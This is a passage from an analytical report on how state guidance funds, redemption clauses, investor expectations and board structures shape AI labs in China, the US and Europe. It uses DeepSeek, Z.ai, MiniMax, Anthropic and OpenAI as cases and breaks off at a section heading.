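Local officials in China change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on what they achieve before they leave, so a factory that opens next year helps them more than a research result in 2035. Many also require the funds they put money into to bring investment back to the area, a rule known as *fantou*. A city that puts 100 million yuan into a fund might require it to bring in 150 million yuan of investment, so a company that wants the fund's money may have to open an office or production line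 there. Jin Yuhang, who runs a venture firm in Sichuan that invests in AI and chips, complained that he had become a "Minister of Investment Promotion", according to Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2025).

Managers of state companies have even less time, because their superiors often assess them every year. Caixin Global's *Impatient State Investors Hamstring Drive for ‘Patient Capital’ to Lead Growth* (2024) cites a source at an investment firm who wanted to invest for the long term but met resistance from the firm's state backers. Wang concludes that the 20-year horizon at the top often becomes a demand for returns within three to five years. Wang bases this on interviews with investors and company staff in China, so it describes common practice rather than a measured average.

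### Redemption clauses

A redemption clause requires a company, and sometimes its founder, to buy back an investor's stake if the company misses a target, most often a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. Wang reports such clauses in more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private equity deals, while Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, puts the share above 90 per cent. Both report that about two thirds of the clauses make the founder personally liable.

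If an investor pays 100 million yuan for shares, with a five-year deadline and compound interest of 8 per cent a year, a company that misses the deadline owes 147 million yuan. The founder may be personally liable for this debt, which can exceed a lifetime's salary, whereas an investor in an ordinary venture deal would have no claim on the founder. China has no national law that lets individuals clear their debts through bankruptcy, and a court can seize the founder's assets, restrict their travel and add their name to a credit blacklist.

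The clause in effect turns shares into a loan when a project runs late, as ambitious research often does. This gives a founder good reason to choose a modest product that can take the company public in five years over a better model that might need eight.

Investors rarely recover all their money through buyback clauses. They win more than 82 per cent of buyback cases but recover the full sum in only 4.62 per cent, according to figures from the law firm Lifeng Partners in Caixin Global's *China’s PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). A company that has missed its targets usually has little cash. It must also formally reduce its capital before it can buy back shares, and ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals* points out that founders have little reason to cooperate with the reduction. Courts are more willing to enforce a clause against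 the founder than against the company. The clauses therefore seem to work better as a threat to founders than as a way to repay investors.

State investors also use buyback clauses. Shenzhen Capital Group, a large venture firm backed by the local government, has sought lawyers for numerous disputes, most of them about buybacks. Caixin Global's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) reports that investors now invoke the clauses far more often because fewer companies can list. Investors also have reason to hurry because a judge on China's highest court said they should generally act within six months of a missed target if the contract sets no period. The comment doesn't bind other courts, and one in Beijing declined to follow it, but waiting is still risky.

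### Attempts to make the money more patient

In January 2025 China's cabinet issued rules meant to address these problems, set out in the General Office of the State Council's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025). Under the rules, assessors should not judge a fund simply by the profit from one project or one year, and no government should set up duplicate funds for the same industry. The rules also encourage local governments to reduce or drop reinvestment requirements. According to Caixin Global's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025), some Chinese investors wanted to go further and create a national fund in which local governments would have no say over investments.

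An adviser quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* said that local investment officers used to care only about land-use targets and now ask whether anyone wants the product. But the rules mostly encourage change rather than require it, and an official who expects to move in three years still has the same career incentives.

The newest national fund's investments are too small to finance a large laboratory, however patient the fund might be. It favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and can invest at most 50 million yuan, or about $7 million, in each, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). Z.ai spent about 26 times that limit on computing for research and training in the first half of 2025. The AI fund is less restricted, but its entire $8.2 billion would have covered only about five months of OpenAI's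 research and development in 2025.

### How the state became the main investor

Foreign venture firms funded China's first internet giants, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and brought staged financing with them. Deals with at least one foreign investor fell from 54.8 per cent of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to about 20 per cent by 2023.

Investors pulled back for several reasons. In 2018 China restricted the savings products that had supplied much of its private venture money. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. They then investigated the taxi app Didi as it listed in New York and had it removed from app stores, and Didi later left the exchange. Chinese companies also risked expulsion from American exchanges under a US law, because of a dispute over audits, so investors could no longer count on selling their shares in New York.

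In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. The rules took effect only in January 2025, but many international firms had already split off or shrunk their Chinese businesses. Most of the fall in foreign investment came before the order, so the order probably sped up the withdrawal rather than causing it. In 2024, foreign-currency funds raised 55.9 billion yuan in China, 48.6 per cent less than the year before, while yuan funds raised 96.1 per cent of the total, according to 联合资信 (2025), a Chinese credit rating firm.

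Wang puts the state's share of new money for venture funds in 2024 at 82 per cent. According to the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba, the data company Zerone puts the state's share of institutional commitments to private equity as a whole at 88.8 per cent. Both figures include money from state-owned companies as well as from government budgets, and neither is specific to AI.

The state's share of commitments to Chinese private equity grew between 2021 and 2024, even as it invested less, mainly because other investors cut back more sharply. CLS's *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025), a summary of Zerone's data, shows total commitments falling from 2.01 trillion yuan in 2021 to 1.28 trillion in 2024. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, puts the state's share in 2021 at just under 79 per cent. These figures imply that state commitments fell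 by more than a quarter, from about 1.58 trillion yuan to 1.13 trillion, while all other commitments fell by about two thirds.

The Chinese state has since tightened its hold on venture capital. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of commitments in 2025. *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026) reports that fundraising then grew by about 50 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 1.05 trillion yuan. By then, state-backed managers controlled 71 per cent of the capital in the market. New rules have made it very hard to start an independent fund, and no new manager succeeded in registering in June 2026.

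Some foreign firms now work with the state instead of avoiding it. CM Venture Capital, a Shanghai firm whose investors include GE, Samsung and BASF, signed agreements in November 2026 to set up yuan funds with development zones in Hohhot and Liuyang (Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups*). The zones want industries that suit their cheap electricity and existing factories, so this foreign money will probably support applied work too.

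### What the funds bought

Beraja and colleagues produced the most detailed account of where guidance funds' money goes. Funds often invest in other funds, which handled 73 per cent of the money, so the economists used China's company register to trace it through up to four layers. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies. They also collected 331,302 records of private investments for comparison.

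The government funds totalled $912 billion across all industries by mid-2023, and AI companies accounted for 23 per cent of the investment. The paper describes the $912 billion both as money invested over a decade and as the funds' total capital. The second description is closer to Wang's figure for commitments, which suggests that companies had received less than $912 billion.

Beraja and colleagues identified AI companies by searching the official descriptions of 80 million businesses for terms such as "machine learning", "robotics" and "big data". About 1.4 million matched, and government funds had invested in 9,623 of them. They invested an average of about $19 million per company, often over several years. Private funds put 21 per cent of their money into AI, almost the same share as government funds, so state ownership alone doesn't seem to have made investors much keener on AI.

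The economists found three main differences between government and private funds, the first of which was location. Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and are over-represented in poorer ones. This may help founders who can't easily move because China restricts where people can settle.

Government funds also chose companies with weaker records. The companies that private funds chose had produced three times as much software, on average, when the investment arrived. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their output by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, but the privately backed ones still produced more in total because they had started from a higher base.

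Of the 4,115 AI companies in the data that received both government and private money, about 71 per cent received the government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. This effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat the government's choice as a sign that a company is promising or fits future policy.

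The evidence doesn't show that government money caused either the growth or the later private investment. Officials may have picked companies that would have grown anyway, and fast growth is easier from a low base. If government funds tend to invest in younger companies, they will usually invest before private investors do, even when private investors ignore the funds' choices. A company with good political connections might attract both government and private money. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something close to an experiment, such as cities that received new government funds for reasons unrelated to their companies' prospects.

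SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* describes an experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu on what Chinese fund managers think of government investors. The managers disliked government money, mainly because they feared political interference, and the best-performing private firms disliked it most. If the best managers avoid the state when they can, some of its money will go to weaker managers, and any difference between state-backed and privately backed results will partly reflect the managers' skill.

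The study also counts a company's software products without measuring their quality. It covers nothing after 2023, so it misses most of what China's language model companies have done. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether the funds' results justify the cost.

### Waste and rapid industrialisation

The first argument that the system is wasteful is that it encourages herding. When Beijing names a priority, local governments rewrite their funds' goals to show loyalty, and private investors follow the state money. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies released so many similar products that the country had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40 per cent of the world's total. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called it "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Investors and officials also proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and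 2024, many of them outside the western provinces that a national plan had designated for them. Many centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

The state is only partly responsible for this. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could pay for their own models, and American investors also crowd into fashionable industries. Humanoid robots are a clearer example of state influence. Chinese regulators published guidelines for the industry in November 2023, local governments set up funds for it, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market.

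Wang argues that the same process builds industries quickly, and cites electric cars as the precedent. About 500 electric car companies started in China between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies and easy licences. About 400 of them closed after the subsidies began to shrink, but the survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold about 38 per cent more battery-powered cars than Tesla.

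AI companies are going through a similar price war, which has cut the price of using a Chinese model through an API by more than 90 per cent. Customers of China's public clouds processed nearly five times as much text with these models in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024.

Both views can be right because investors can lose money on something that benefits everyone else. If 95 of 100 companies fail, their backers lose nearly everything, but customers still gain from the low prices of the other five. Engineers and suppliers also take what they learned to the survivors. Nobody knows whether China could have had the same car industry with 100 failed companies instead of 400.

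The comparison with cars works better for applied deployment than for frontier models. Competing carmakers can each find ways to cut costs, and a country benefits from having many suppliers. Training the world's best model requires one laboratory to have a huge number of chips. If China had divided 130,000 advanced chips equally among its 130 models, each would have had 1,000, or about a quarter as many as Mistral used for Large 4. Herding can therefore help a country put AI to use while making it harder to build a better model.

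### When the state can't stop paying

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for a problem he saw in socialist economies. A company has a soft budget constraint if it can expect the state to rescue it when it can't pay its bills, and a hard one if it would have to close.

A local government fund might invest 100 million yuan in an AI company whose model then disappoints. Finishing the product would take another 100 million and bring in 80 million. A private investor would refuse, because the new money would lose 20 million. An official might approve it anyway, valuing the saved jobs and the avoidance of a public failure at 30 million. Each rescue can look reasonable at the time, but founders who expect one have less reason to avoid bad projects or close them early.

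A state with a soft budget constraint gives up the option to abandon a project. It also removes financing risk, which could help a frontier laboratory that needs several attempts to succeed. But officials would have to distinguish a laboratory that needs more time from one that will never succeed, which is difficult.

China's record on rescuing failing companies is mixed. The state let hundreds of electric car companies fail, but after Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group, defaulted on its debts in 2020, investors with state backing took it over in 2022. This suggests that small companies can't rely on a rescue, while a company important to national policy perhaps can. Many young AI companies face nearly the opposite of a soft budget constraint, because their redemption clauses can let investors seek repayment from the founder after the company has spent the money.

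The state can also protect private investors from losses. RIETI's *China in Transition* describes funds in which private investors get their money back before the state does. If such a fund starts with 30 million yuan from the state and 70 million from private investors, then falls to 80 million, the private investors can recover all 70 million, leaving the state with 10 million. Private investors therefore have less reason to care whether the fund's investments were chosen well.

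### State finance in other countries

China is unusual mainly in how much state equity it uses. Wang reports that the committed capital of China's guidance funds is about twenty times the record amount held in 2025 by the Small Business Investment Company programme, the American government's scheme for investing alongside private firms. *Financing Technological Innovation in China* (Li and Ban, 2025) also distinguishes guidance funds, which many state bodies own jointly, from the government venture funds of Europe and South Korea.

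Elsewhere, governments usually work with private investors. In *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors*, Bai, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) studied 755 government programmes for young companies around the world and found that governments and private investors worked together more where the local venture market was already well developed. A country with shallow capital markets may therefore struggle to copy such a programme, because it has fewer experienced investors to work with.

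In August 2025, the United States bought about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company in grants and other support but not yet paid out. It took no seat on the board. The deal gave taxpayers a share of any future profit but gave Intel little money it wasn't already expecting, so state ownership can rise without a similar rise in state funding.

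The European Union has chosen to finance infrastructure. It plans to build AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres that governments and private companies would pay for together. In 2025 the European Commission set out to raise €20 billion for up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and the plan has since grown. A centre of that size would have about 26 times as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4.

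That could remove one obstacle for a European laboratory, but only if the laboratory can use much of a centre for months at a time. A gigafactory also has to serve universities, manufacturers and hospitals, and its private owners will want paying customers. If officials divide the computing capacity among hundreds of users, Europe will get more AI put to practical use and many small models.

### Whether a state has paid for a frontier training run

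With one possible exception, no government is publicly known to have paid for a whole training run that clearly aimed to beat the world's best model. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute funded largely by the Chinese state, announced Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. It used only some of them at a time, so the comparison exaggerates its power, but the institute claimed record results on several tests.

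Other state-funded models trailed the leading ones. France provided the public supercomputer used to train BLOOM, a 2022 model about the size of GPT-3, which was then two years old. In 2023 a research institute owned by the Abu Dhabi government released Falcon 180B, one of the best open-weight models of its time, but OpenAI's GPT-4 was already ahead of it.

South Korea's government has been explicit about following the leading AI developers. In 2025 it chose five teams to build national models, gave them access to chips and data, and set a target of at least 95 per cent of the leading models' performance. It planned to review the teams regularly and drop the weakest. This is staged financing with the state as the investor, so a team will find it hard to defend a risky method that gives poor early results.

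States fund part of frontier AI development when they buy shares in laboratories. Gulf and Singaporean funds have helped finance Anthropic, and Chen finds Chinese state money behind both Z.ai and DeepSeek. In these cases, the laboratory proposes the training run, and the state is one of many investors.

Cost alone doesn't explain why governments have held back. A budget of $20 billion a year would be less than 2 per cent of the capital committed to China's guidance funds. But to give that much to a single laboratory, Beijing would have to bypass the regional funds, local officials and private managers who now divide the money, and then find enough advanced chips for the laboratory to buy. A failed attempt to overtake OpenAI may also leave an official with very little to show for the money, whereas an official who spent the same sum on a data centre would still have the building if the first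 model failed.

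## What investors expect and who controls the lab

Investors can influence labs through their choice of which ones to fund, the plans that labs promise them, and the use of legal rights to force a decision. The first two matter even when an investor has almost no votes, as with Amazon at Anthropic.

### Choice, promises and force

Investors can change what a country builds through their choice of which founders to fund, without persuading or telling any founder to change plans. Suppose ten founders want money, five to train general models and five to write software for hospitals. If investors fund only the first five, the country gets five general-model labs.

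Investors' preferences also affect how much of a company its founder has to sell. A laboratory that investors value at $60 billion can raise another $4 billion by selling about 6 per cent of the enlarged company. If they value it at $12 billion, it must sell 25 per cent to raise the same sum.

A founder sells shares by describing a plan. Dropping the plan later may not break any contract, but the shares will probably lose value and the next funding round will be harder to raise. Employees often own shares too, so some may leave for a rival whose shares are rising.

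Investors' legal power over a laboratory comes mainly from control rights, which are the votes, board seats and vetoes that decide who sets a company's direction. Loan conditions and redemption clauses can also force a decision. Other terms limit a laboratory's options less directly. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that Alibaba paid for some of its stakes in Chinese laboratories partly with credits for its own cloud, which tied the laboratories to Alibaba's computers.

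OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed how much pressure people without votes can apply. A non-profit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its members. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to the staff revolt and pressure from investors, but notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. Investors might well have failed without the staff, whose shares would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed.

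Investors in public companies increasingly accept weak voting rights. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This doesn't show that founders with secure control run companies better, because the most promising companies can probably demand such terms from eager investors.

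### What a high price assumes

Suppose a lab has revenue of $200 million a year, and its managers must choose between building products with existing models and trying to train a model far better than any other. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Applied plan | Frontier plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 5% |
| Value in five years if it succeeds | $20bn | $5,000bn |
| Value in five years if it fails | $0 | $5bn |
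| Average value in five years | $18bn | $255bn |
| Value today, if investors require 20% a year | $7.2bn | $102bn |

For the frontier plan, the average is 0.05 × 5,000 + 0.95 × 5, or about 255. Dividing by 1.2⁵ (about 2.49) gives the value today.

Investors who buy shares at a price that values the laboratory at $100 billion, or 500 times its revenue, must be counting on the frontier plan. If managers switched to the applied plan, success would be 18 times as likely, but the shares would lose about 93 per cent of their value. Investors could resist the change without a vote by selling their shares or refusing to buy more.

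Raising the chance of the vast payoff by one percentage point adds about $20 billion to the value today, nearly three times what the whole applied plan is worth. Managers who want a higher share price therefore have more reason to improve those odds slightly than to perfect their products. A new model with record scores might persuade investors that the odds have improved, while a contract with a hospital probably wouldn't.

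Nobody can measure a 5 per cent chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance were 2 per cent, the frontier plan would be worth $42 billion, and investors who paid $100 billion would have paid more than twice what it was worth and might not find out for years.

A high valuation doesn't always depend on an unlikely outcome. Anthropic's listing valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which an investor could justify by expecting several more years of fast growth in its existing business. But if customers switch to whichever lab has the best model, even ordinary growth requires expensive training runs.

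### DeepSeek's investors

DeepSeek does not fit easily into any simple rule about which kinds of funding lead to which kinds of AI. According to Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, Liang Wenfeng launched the lab in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had founded. DeepSeek took no outside investment for its first three years, so unlike most young Chinese companies, it had no funding rounds to prepare for and no investors who could demand a stock market listing.

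DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that neither he nor the first few dozen staff thought about making a fortune or going public, and that anyone who did would not have joined. A lab can usually set those goals aside only if it has patient capital, meaning money whose owner accepts many years without a return. DeepSeek got it from a private trading business rather than a venture fund, a large technology company or the state.

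By 2026, funding from one man's hedge fund was no longer enough for DeepSeek. China Money Network (2026), summarising a CNBC report, links the lab's search for outside money to the rising cost of AI and the need to keep its staff. A lab without outside investors has no market price for its shares, so they are harder to use as a reward for researchers whom rivals want to hire.

DeepSeek then raised money twice in about four months. The table combines press reports with company registration records.

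| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50bn yuan ($7.4bn) | About 105.5bn yuan (nearly $16bn) |
| Valuation afterwards | About 400bn yuan | About 615.5bn yuan |
| Largest contributors | Liang, with about 20bn yuan | Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL, each with about 9.6% of the round |
| State-backed investors | The National AI Industry Investment Fund | China Mobile, China Telecom and a company under Citic Securities, among others |
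| Reported terms | Five-year lock-up; no votes or board seats for most investors | Not disclosed |

Liang was the largest investor in the June funding round of his own company, DeepSeek. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said Liang had repeatedly told investors that the goal was artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities. The source said DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

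Huxiu's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026) gathers reports that Liang held 84.29 per cent of the company after that round and that outside investors could not sell for five years. DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms, and the reports disagree on some details. Huxiu, for example, says Liang had all the votes but also that the national AI fund had a vote on computing matters. If the fund did have a vote, it was the only outsider with one, despite being one of the smallest known investors. It reportedly put in 1 billion yuan, 2 per cent of the round, which would have bought about 0.25 per cent of the company.

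The October investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If Liang neither bought nor sold shares in that round, his 84.29 per cent would have fallen to about 70 per cent. Chinese company law generally requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's charter, so he could probably still change DeepSeek's alone. China Mobile provided about 7.7 per cent of the money, which gives it an indirect stake of about 1.3 per cent.

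DeepSeek could also choose its investors. It preferred government and corporate money and turned away funds that had raised money from individuals. Yicai Global describes overwhelming demand, and DeepSeek doubled its original target of 50 billion yuan. But China Money Network reports that the round took longer than planned because some potential investors hesitated over the valuation. Both accounts may be true if many companies wanted shares but disagreed about the price.

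These investors bought shares knowing that Liang put general intelligence ahead of profit. If they believed him, they would expect frontier research and see a turn toward ordinary products as a broken promise. But DeepSeek's new shareholders also include the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker Vivo, which could all use AI in their products. Although Liang can outvote them, he may find them harder to ignore if he needs their money again.

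### State stakes as a form of governance

Zhang argues that Beijing's investment in DeepSeek is a way to coordinate the industry as well as support the company. In this view, the Chinese state behaves like the owner of a large digital platform. It attracts companies with subsidies, makes rules for how they deal with one another, and restricts how they can leave. Buying a stake gives it another way to keep a laboratory's work in line with national plans.

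The national AI fund's money came from the third round of the Big Fund, which the government set up to reduce China's dependence on foreign chips. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and if they run well on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, developers have more reason to buy those chips. The state could therefore gain from a small stake in DeepSeek even if the company never made a profit.

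This argument is hard to test, although the reported vote on computing would fit it. DeepSeek had already worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models before the fund's investment was complete, so the stake can't have started that work. American export controls also give any Chinese laboratory a strong reason to use domestic chips. And Beijing can influence a company through regulation without owning any of it, as it did with Alibaba and Didi.

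Public ownership can also weaken a government's control. Zhang reports that the Trump administration discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other American labs, and warns that a government shareholder might hesitate to act against a company over safety or competition. Strict rules could reduce the value of the government's shares. China's government has the same conflict of interest when it regulates a lab that its funds partly own.

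### Control at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The directors have wide freedom to decide when to accept lower profits for the sake of that purpose, so it matters a great deal who appoints them.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through a single special share with no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangement is meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One of the trust's five seats was vacant when the company filed to go public.

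Through a jointly owned company, Anthropic's seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Issuing new shares doesn't reduce that percentage, so Anthropic can keep selling stock to pay for computing without weakening the founders' control. The founders together also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, more than the 1.127 billion that Anthropic sold to the public in November. Anthropic warns in the filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

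The founders keep their power only while enough of them stay and agree. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary votes, so public shareholders could decide the matter. The share disappears if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust would then largely run the company.

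Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to a legal paper described by Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can now overrule it. The listing therefore seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders, but the details are uncertain because the trust's agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

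OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, even though Microsoft holds a slightly larger stake. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 per cent and the foundation's at 26 per cent.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | An independent trust | The non-profit foundation |
| That body's financial interest | None for its trustees | About 26% of the company |
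| Main corporate backers | Amazon and Google, with shares that carry almost no votes | Microsoft, with about 27% but no power to appoint the board |
| Who could weaken the arrangement | Founders and employees together | OpenAI, if state attorneys general agree |

Both structures make it hard for outside investors to install leaders who would cut research to raise profits quickly. A rival also can't take over Anthropic by buying its ordinary shares, because those shares never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote. Both companies could therefore keep betting on frontier scaling for years against the wishes of most of their investors, as long as they could pay for it.

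Neither structure removes the need to raise money. In 2023 OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make staff or investors accept the decision. The same could happen at Anthropic if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before the listing, cited OpenAI's crisis as a reason to doubt that formal power would be effective in practice.

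OpenAI's foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. Its stake and rights to more shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. A foundation that wants to fund charitable work has reason to want a high share price, even if nobody on its board profits personally.

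The foundation's board also overlaps with the company's. Bret Taylor chairs both, and two bank chiefs joined both in July 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI再纳两名金融老将，IPO棋局渐明* (2026). Directors who know the company well may make better decisions, but the foundation can't provide much of an outside check if the same people sit on both boards. A Harvard law scholar quoted by Fortune expects further pressure when OpenAI goes public. He said that if the structure made it hard to get a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement.

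Voting rights don't protect anyone from the founders' own plans. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as proposing to automate AI research with AI and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. New shareholders can't force Anthropic to carry out this plan, but the price they paid for their shares depends on it, and employees who own shares would also lose money if the founders gave it up.

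### What listing did to Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax have shareholders who can sell at any time. Z.ai was valued at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and at $65 billion by 17 July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the American government centre that tests AI models. The July value was about 620 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million.

That ratio exaggerates how much investors were betting on a distant payoff, because Z.ai's sales were growing extremely fast. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $1.6 billion in August. The July market value was about 40 times that figure, which projects recent sales over a full year and can overstate revenue if customers leave.

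The two companies' results for the first half of 2026 show how quickly their businesses changed. Z.ai's dollar figures are converted from yuan.

| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142m, up 400% | $117m, up 283% |
| Share from cloud and business services, a year earlier | 15% | 30% |
| Share from cloud and business services, first half of 2026 | 87% | 63% |
| Net loss | $309m, down 12% | $358m, down 11% |
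| Adjusted loss, leaving out certain non-cash items | $293m, up 12% | $293m, up 111% |

Z.ai used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, but now earns most of it by running the models itself and charging for use. MiniMax used to depend on consumer apps. Revenue from those apps doubled, but sales to businesses and developers rose eightfold, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026). Both companies could tell shareholders that net losses had narrowed, even though adjusted losses had grown.

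Z.ai also increased its research and development spending by a third from a year earlier, to 2.13 billion yuan (about $318 million), while spending less on marketing and administration, according to 李 (2026) in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. The ratio of research spending to revenue fell from about 8.4 in the first half of 2025 to 2.2 a year later. It fell only because sales grew faster than research spending, so it doesn't show that Z.ai became more cautious.

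In July, Z.ai sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4.0 billion) to pay for training, computing and product development. That would cover more than six years of research at the first-half rate, but spending will probably rise well above that rate because Z.ai is training a new base model that it describes as larger in effective scale. The first-half accounts end before the sale, so they don't show how the company will divide the money.

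A lab can turn toward products without doing less work on its models. The analyst Wang Chao, quoted in 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), said that income from selling access to a model depends almost entirely on how capable the model is. Z.ai doubled its average price for this access in 2026 while usage rose more than fortyfold. Its best-selling product is the model itself, which customers can easily compare with a rival's.

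Investors seemed to reward model quality too. At the end of August, Z.ai was worth 4.6 times as much as MiniMax, although its first-half revenue was only about 1.2 times as large. *MiniMax与智谱上半年财报对比* (2026), an analysis republished by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, attributes the difference to Z.ai's stronger models. Faster growth probably explains some of it, since Z.ai's annualised revenue in August was about twice MiniMax's. Either way, MiniMax's managers can see that a better model might raise their share price and make new funding cheaper.

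Listing has also brought more immediate pressure. Rules that stop early shareholders from selling expire in stages, and when some expired in July, MiniMax's shares fell 18 per cent in a day. Z.ai's shares rose at first and then dropped sharply. By 1 September they traded at HK$1,230, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), 23 per cent below the price investors had paid in July. Many more shares in both companies become available for sale in January 2027, so managers have good reason to want strong sales or an impressive model to announce by then.

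Listing gave Z.ai money for larger models, but it is harder to show that listing caused either company's move toward business customers. Many laboratories, listed or not, wanted the same customers in 2026. Laboratories could also raise large sums without listing. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion privately in its two rounds, nearly six times what Z.ai raised in its July sale, though Z.ai had also raised money when it listed.

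Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory that makes the Kimi models, plans to list in early 2027. Investors valued it at $30 billion in June and $50 billion by October. Z.ai wants a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital. DeepSeek may also list in Shanghai in early 2027, despite what Liang said about its original aims, and has hired Citic Securities to prepare. If the reported five-year lock-up still applies, DeepSeek's June investors couldn't sell until 2031. Once listed, the company would still have to publish accounts showing how much it earns and how much of its new money goes into research.

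## Whether finance or something else decides a country's path

Building a model better than any that exists takes large sums long before the model earns anything. Countries differ in how many investors and companies will pay on those terms. The terms also affect what a funded laboratory attempts. If this is true, a country with plenty of money from backers who tolerate losses should do more frontier work, and a country without it should mostly apply what others have already shown to be possible.

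The argument needs one more assumption, which is that money is scarcer than anything else a laboratory needs. Suppose a laboratory has $2 billion to spend on chips that cost $40,000 each. It can afford 50,000. If suppliers will sell it only 20,000, it has $1.2 billion left over, and another billion from investors would not get it a single extra chip. As a formula:

Chips a laboratory can use = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (chips on offer)

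Finance limits a laboratory's development if the laboratory runs out of money while sellers still have chips to offer it. Otherwise, chip supply is the limit. Several Chinese laboratories seem to have gone from lacking money to lacking chips during 2026.

### How well the argument holds up

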